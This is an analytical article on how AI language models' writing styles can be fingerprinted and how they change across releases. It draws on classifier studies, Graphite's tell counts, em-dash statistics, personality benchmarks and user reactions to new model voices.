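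Even expert readers can miss a repeated habit if they see one pair of answers at a time, so the tester should also give each reader a batch of one model's answers to different prompts and ask what the answers have in common.

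## Tracking the voice of a model family across versions

Readers who see a batch of one model's answers can often say what the answers have in common, and software can usually identify the model from a single answer. A family's voice changes with each release, but a version that has lost its best-known habits may be just as easy to identify as the previous one, and readers may not like it any better.

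### Identifying a model from its answers

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between just two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*.

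To find out what gave the models away, the researchers removed or rewrote parts of the answers and trained new classifiers on the results.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Another model's paraphrase | 91.4% |
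| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Removing all punctuation and formatting, including em dashes, lowered the classifier's accuracy by only two percentage points. Most of the evidence was in the word choice. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often referred back to the prompt with "according to the text". The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model about half the time.

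The results for paraphrases are more surprising, because a paraphrase replaces many of those words. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in what they say, probably rightly, since ChatGPT tended to explain at length and Claude to keep to the main points. But a paraphrase can also preserve the order of the points and the length of the answer. The classifier was trained on paraphrases too, so it could learn what each model's answers look like after rewriting. A classifier trained only on original answers might do worse.

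Style instructions didn't hide the source either. In a test of four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3% with no instruction, 93.0% with a 100-word limit and 91.4% with an instruction to use plain text.

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. A classifier trying to distinguish four sizes of Qwen2.5 was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that the four models share much of their voice, although they are sizes of one generation, not successive versions.

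A developer could change a model family's voice in a single release by replacing the fine-tuning examples. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell those copies apart 98.9% of the time.

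The researchers' method for measuring resemblance between different companies' models would also work for versions of one model. They trained a classifier on all the models except one, then used it to classify the missing model's answers. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A tester could train a classifier on last year's Claude, GPT and Gemini models and measure what share of a new Claude's answers it attributes to the old Claude. The classifier can only attribute answers to models it was trained on, so a high share would mean that the old Claude is the closest match of the three, but the resemblance may still be weak.

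These models date from 2024, but newer work also finds distinctive styles. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), which examines whether models that handle images have similar signatures, cites other research that identified models from their text even after it was paraphrased or translated. In 2026, *The Economist* had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its articles from short summaries, then compared them with the originals. The comparison covered 1.2 million words. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quotes the finding that word choice and punctuation distinguish AI prose. To check that it wasn't just measuring its own house style, *The Economist* also compared the AI articles with American journalism and excerpts from popular novels.

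Detectors such as Pangram try to identify whether a machine wrote a text, not which machine wrote it. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors and found that Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, whichever model had written the text. Its accuracy largely held on passages of under 50 words and on text rewritten by "humanizer" software to avoid detection. If Pangram still flags a new model's prose, the model still writes differently from humans, but it may no longer sound anything like its predecessor.

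### What changed between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

The most detailed recent comparison of versions is Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026). Graphite is a digital marketing agency, but it has put its articles and counts online for others to check. It compared articles by ten models with human articles from before ChatGPT's release, on 9,974 matched topics. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model received the same prompt, which didn't ask it to imitate people or avoid known habits.

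Graphite counts a word, phrase or "frame" as a tell if a model uses it at least twice as often as people do and above a minimum frequency. A frame is a pattern with a gap in it, such as "why _ matters".

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes, compared with human articles | about the same | about 99% fewer | 88% fewer |
| Tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
| Divergence from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
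| Mannered prose, from 0 to 100 (human articles: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) found that Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words and Opus 5.5 used 0.015, or one in about 67,000 words. The first version of the study, published in September, found that Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as the human writers. The change therefore took Claude from a normal rate to one so low that an em dash in an article is now evidence that Opus 5.5 didn't write it.

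The divergence fell by 19% while the number of tells fell by only 4%. The two can change by different amounts because the divergence compares how often two sets of texts use each single word, so very common words have a large effect on it. If "the" makes up 6% of the words in human articles and 4% in a model's, that difference adds about 30 times as much to the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a word that people use once per million words and the model uses 100 times. A model can therefore lower its divergence a lot by using common words at closer to human rates, while keeping nearly all of its odd phrases. A comparison of single words also misses a phrase such as "this matters", which Opus 5.5 uses 116 times as often as people, if the model uses "this" and "matters" at normal rates elsewhere.

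The number of tells can also mislead, because it depends on a cut-off. If a phrase falls from 50 times the human rate to three times, it still counts as a tell, even though readers would see it far less often. But a drop from 2.1 times to 1.9 times, which nobody would notice, removes a phrase from the count.

The total also doesn't show how many tells the new version lost and gained. Opus 5 uses "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5. The Claude app's prompt for Fable 5.1 listed "genuinely" among the words to avoid. Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often.

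Graphite reports that 45% of all the tells it found in GPT-5.6 Sol or its successor, GPT-6 Astra, appeared in both. This is a percentage of the combined list, so Astra may have kept a larger share of Sol's tells. If each model had about 3,700 tells, they would share about 2,300 out of a combined 5,100, and Astra would have kept about 62% of Sol's. If the two Opus models overlapped to the same degree, Opus 5.5 would have dropped about 1,050 of its predecessor's tells and gained about 930 new ones, for a net fall of only 118.

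### Claude and GPT moved in different directions

Claude's list of tells has shrunk with each version that Graphite reports, from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6, with further drops in Opus 5 and 5.5. Claude's word use has also moved closer to that of people, while GPT's has moved further away. Astra's divergence is 0.109, which is 8% higher than Sol's 0.101 and about twice that of Opus 5.5. Astra also has slightly more tells than Sol.

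Yet Astra looks more human if one checks only well-known tells. It uses words such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often than the human writers do, and its mannered-prose score is close to theirs. It differs more in how often it corrects and qualifies its statements. It uses phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people do, and "not necessarily" 17 times as often as Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 uses more superlatives, with "the most powerful" appearing 24 times as often as in Astra's writing.

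The mannered-prose scores are Claude Opus 5's judgements of articles on 1,000 of the topics, not counts. A judge from the same family would normally be suspected of bias, but Opus 5 scored its own articles far worse than Astra's. If it did score its own writing too generously, the true improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would probably be larger than the 37% that Graphite reports. A more serious worry is that Opus 5 may miss flourishes that it also uses, and only human readers could check that.

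Mannered prose also shows that a family's voice needn't change in one direction. Claude's score rose by 19% between Opus 4 and Opus 5, which puts Opus 4 at about 14. Opus 5.5 then scored lower than both.

Graphite can't tell from these figures why a habit changed, because it has only the models' output. OpenAI was able to trace ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a particular reward because it had its own training records. Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, told Franzen that developers probably test for particular tells and try to remove them, but he called this a guess.

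Human writing changes too, which matters when tracking a model family for several years. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes a study of more than 730,000 hours of podcasts, which found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "showcase", became more common in people's speech after its release. Graphite avoids this problem by using the same set of old articles for every comparison.

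### Why a voice survives the loss of a famous tell

A classifier can identify an author by combining many weak clues. Suppose an article contains eight phrases, each three times as common in Claude's writing as in other models'. If the phrases occur independently, together they multiply the odds that Claude wrote the article by 3⁸, or 6,561. If Anthropic trains Claude to stop using one of the phrases, the other seven still multiply the odds by 2,187. Real phrases tend to occur together, so the true numbers would be lower, but losing one clue in eight would still make little difference.

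Graphite's results leave Opus 5.5 with far more than eight clues. About 65% of the tells in the September study were unique to one model family, so many of them point to a particular developer, not just to AI. Sun and colleagues' classifier also hardly needed punctuation, so software could very likely still identify Opus 5.5 without the em dashes. It is less certain whether people could, and Graphite didn't ask readers to guess who wrote the articles. Most readers know only a few tells, so a model that drops those may well go unnoticed for a while.

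### The same models in chat

Graphite's articles may not represent the answers people get in conversation. Arena counted features of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5's answers from August and September 2026. *AI写作特征减少* (IT之家, 2026), another Chinese report, includes figures from this count.

| Feature | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
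| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 |

Arena's and Graphite's figures both show that the em dash nearly disappeared, but Opus 5 used it about five times as often in Arena's chats as in Graphite's articles. Chat users had good reason to think of the dash as Claude's signature, even though Opus 5 used it no more often than people did in the articles.

Opus 5.5 writes shorter sentences but longer answers than the earlier model, so "more concise" would describe only its sentences. Arena reports that ten of its 12 measures improved, but Arena itself chose which direction counts as an improvement. Arena's visitors also write their own requests, and it posted its figures four days after Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, so the two models may have answered rather different questions. That could explain a 6% difference in length, but it is unlikely to explain a 95%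 fall in em dashes.

Clark and colleagues also found fewer features that may slow readers down in Opus 5.5 than in Opus 5. Three separate groups have therefore found large changes between the same two models, using different texts and mostly different features. Together, their results are much stronger evidence that the style changed than any one study, but they don't show whether people prefer the new style.

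### Fewer em dashes and less natural answers

AA-PersonalityBench, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, comes closer to answering that question. Each model answers the same 900 English questions without a system prompt, so the answers show its default voice. 爱范儿 reports that Claude Fable 5.2's answers were 43% shorter than those of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and that em dashes fell from 6.4 per answer to about one in every 20 answers.

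Shorter answers explain only a little of that fall. Fable 5.2's answers are 43% shorter, and at the old rate per word they would still have about 3.6 em dashes each. They have about 0.05, so the rate per word fell by almost 99%.

The benchmark also ranks the models on traits. A model at the 86th percentile for a trait shows more of it than 86% of the models in the comparison.

| Trait | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
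|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer first | 36th percentile | 86th |
| Expresses itself directly | 60th | 86th |
| Richness of information, a combined index | 96th | 47th |
| Density of information | 100th | 55th |

On these measures, the new voice is more direct and less informative. The fall in density suggests that more than style may have changed, because cutting only padding should have raised it. Fable 5.2 seems to have left out details and qualifications as well, and some users will miss them. The size of the loss is unclear because a percentile depends on the other models' scores. If many models have similar scores, a small change in score can cause a large change in percentile.

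The most surprising result is that Fable 5.2 sounded less natural than Fable 5.1, with an estimated win rate of only 25% in direct comparisons. Someone who had only counted em dashes would have concluded that the newer model's style had greatly improved.

One possible reason is that short, direct answers lack the connecting remarks that people make in conversation. Another is that the judge favours longer answers. 爱范儿 doesn't report whether people or models made the judgements, or how many comparisons there were, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the 25%. A tester could check for a length bias by limiting Fable 5.1's answers to the usual length of Fable 5.2's. If the older model still wins three quarters of the comparisons, length isn't the explanation. An editor could test the effect of the dashes alone by replacing those in Fable 5.1's answers with commas and full stops, then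 having the same judges compare the edited answers with the originals.

Anthropic's claim that testers found Fable 5.2 clearer could still be correct. An answer that starts with the conclusion is easy to use, even if it sounds stiff. The result also doesn't contradict Graphite's, since Graphite studied Opus, and a model's word use can move closer to that of humans without its writing sounding natural to a judge.

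The finding that Fable 5.2 writes less applies only to its default answers in this test. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis calls the model "very verbose" at its highest effort setting. At that setting, the model produced 275 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 72.8 million. That total probably includes hidden reasoning, which API customers pay for but chat users don't read.

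### How users react to a changed voice

OpenAI learned how much a model's voice can matter to users when it released GPT‑5 on 7 August 2025. It made GPT‑5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users complained that the new model was cold and curt, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT‑5 performed better in most ways.

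The protest was an imperfect measure of what users thought of GPT‑5's style. ChatGPT used a program to choose which version of GPT‑5 answered each request, and Altman said the program had failed for part of the launch, making GPT‑5 seem less intelligent than it was. Some people were also angry that a product they paid for had changed overnight. Users who liked the new voice had little reason to post about it, so the complaints show that some people cared a great deal but not how many.

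On 15 August, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT‑5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". It reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests. A user who sees these phrases every day may well start to find them insincere. GPT‑5.1 followed in November with a warmer default and more personality presets, so users who disliked the warmth could choose another preset.

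OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. This figure understates how many users preferred the old voice, because only paying users could select GPT-4o. If one user in 20 was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. They also had to pick it from a menu, and many people never change a default. On the other hand, some of the users who had complained in August may have come to like the new voice, or stopped noticing it, after several months of adjustments to GPT‑5 and its successors.

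People can welcome a changed voice too. Parrott and Shipper (2026) tested Fable 5.1 for about a week and reviewed it in *Vibe Check* for the newsletter company Every. They had found Fable 5 hard to understand, and were relieved that its successor used plain language and had fewer tells. The Fable 5.1 outputs they measured also had a lower reading grade level than those of Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model didn't always follow instructions about length and number, writing 1,288 words when they asked for 1,000 and giving eight themes when they asked for three to six.

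A new voice may also annoy people in a way that no existing test measures. On 30 November 2026, a Hacker News user complained that Opus 5.5 was condescending. The same day, micjm (2026) tested the complaint in *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model*, using about 3,000 pairs of closing messages from AI agents. With the models' names hidden, a judge called Jev picked the more condescending message in each pair, and micjm turned the choices into ratings. Of the 12 models, Opus 5.5 was rated the most condescending and GPT-6.2 Sol the least.

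This is a good way to follow up a complaint quickly, but some model will rank first even if none is very condescending. The blogger recognised this and also ran a version in which Jev could answer "neither". The ratings still depend on what Jev counts as condescension, and a sample of human judgements would show whether people agree.

The blogger also found that the more condescending models tended to rank higher with voters on an agent leaderboard. The blogger writes that the correlation of 0.57 "looks real", but with only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.86, so there may be no relationship. If there is one, it might mean that voters like condescension, or only that more capable models sound more condescending. Confidence ratings from the same judge didn't rise with leaderboard position, which makes it less likely that Jev was mistaking confidence for condescension.

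A developer could learn more by introducing a new voice gradually than from any of these complaints and reviews. It would give the new version to a random half of its existing users, leave the other half with the old one, and ask both groups to rate the answers on the first day and again a month later. If the new version's ratings start low and then catch up, people mainly disliked the change itself, but if they stay low, people dislike the voice. The developer should also report results separately for the old model's heaviest users, because an average over all users could hide the reactions of the people who care most about how it sounds.
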